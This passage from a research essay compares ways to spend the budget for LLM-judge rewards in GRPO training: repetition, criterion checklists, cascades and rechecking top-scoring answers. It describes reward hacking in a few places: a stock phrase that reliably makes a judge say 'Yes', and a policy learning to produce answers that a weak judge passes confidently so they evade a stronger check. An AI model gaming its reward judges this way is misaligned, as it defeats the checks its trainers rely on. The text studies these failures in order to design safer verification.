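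More accurate probes did not produce better policies. Probes on the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models were slightly more accurate on fixed answers, but the policies trained with them reached only 0.588 and 0.506. Xie and colleagues suspect that the larger probes gave too many answers nearly the same extreme score, leaving GRPO little difference to learn from.

### Other ways to spend the money

A developer with a budget of ten calls per answer could ask one question ten times instead of asking ten sub-questions. Averaging K answers divides the random part of the judge's error variance by K but doesn't reduce its biases. If a stock phrase makes the judge output "Yes" once, it will probably do so all ten times, so repetition offers little protection against reward hacking.

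Kwok and colleagues tested repetition and splitting with the same judge. Using sixteen evaluations instead of one raised accuracy from 74.7 to about 77.5 percent. Averaging three criteria (whether the attempt met the requirements, whether its output had the right form, and whether the logs showed errors) reached 78.3 percent, compared with 75.2 to 76.4 percent for any one of them. Splitting was slightly more accurate, but it isn't clear that it used fewer model calls. Each criterion alone scored higher than a single evaluation, so the figures for the criteria may already include some repetition.

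In the best training evidence for splitting, the checklist also used more scores than the single rating. Viswanathan and colleagues drew 25 scores per answer for the single rating and 25 per item for the checklist. They also tried fewer scores per item. At three per item, an eight-item checklist needs 24 scores per answer, close to the single rating's 25, and results on IFEval and InFoBench held up. Training on the single rating had lowered performance on both benchmarks. Splitting therefore probably does better on these two tests even with the same number of scores, although a program also helped score some checklist items.

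A stronger judge gave much less credit for unmet criteria in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, but that study didn't hold cost constant. Gains on ordinary answers can be harder to see. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) graded the reports of three AI research systems with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and with Gemini 3 Flash, which cost five to six times less. Both judges ranked the systems in the same order but agreed on only 78.5 percent of the individual criteria. Averages over many questions hide such disagreements, but GRPO uses the score of every answer.

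Longer reasoning helped little in the decision-model comparison. Raising the effort setting from medium to high increased the cost by 25 percent for Luna, 33 percent for DeepSeek and 108 percent for Gemini. The language models still repeated 97 percent of Jev's most confident errors, compared with 96 percent in the main runs. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* found that small judges at low effort gave exam answers the same scores as the most expensive judges did, provided the rubric contained the official answer. Without the rubric, reasoning effort started to matter. For tasks with a known answer, it is therefore better to spend money on writing the rubric once than on longer reasoning in every call.

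A cascade uses a cheap judge for everything and passes only its uncertain verdicts to an expensive one. Rao and Callison-Burch calculated from their recorded verdicts that a cascade with Jev first and separate calls to a language model as backup could match the best language model for less than half its cost on seven of nine datasets. Accuracy rose by at most 1.5 points over the best single judge when they chose the uncertainty threshold on separate data. With one-call grading as the backup, the saving was that large on only four datasets, because a single uncertain criterion triggers a full call. On one set of dialogue replies, 38 percent of the verdicts were uncertain, but 82 percent of the replies had at least one uncertain verdict.

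Sending only a weaker judge's uncertain verdicts to a stronger judge is a poor fit for training, because the policy learns to produce answers that the weaker judge accepts with confidence, and those never reach the stronger one. Rechecking the highest-scoring answers would be safer. Suppose a training step produces 2,048 answers. The weaker judge rates each answer once, and the stronger judge then checks the top two of every eight against ten separate criteria. That takes 2,048 + 5,120 = 7,168 calls, about a third of the 20,480 needed to check every answer against all ten criteria. The recheck catches inflated scores, but it can't correct the score of a good answer that the weaker judge rated too low to be rechecked.

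Rechecking only the high scorers suits best-of-N sampling better, because only the winner matters. Kwok and colleagues use a version of this with the same judge throughout. Comparing all pairs among 20 candidates takes 190 comparisons. Their method first makes 20 comparisons, with each candidate in two of them, and then compares every candidate with the few leaders, which brings the total to 74 if there are three leaders. It picked better candidates than earlier methods with fewer comparisons, but the test compared ways of ranking candidates and did not compare split judgements with a single question. For training, rechecking only the high scorers seems to be untested against full decomposed verification using the same amount of compute.
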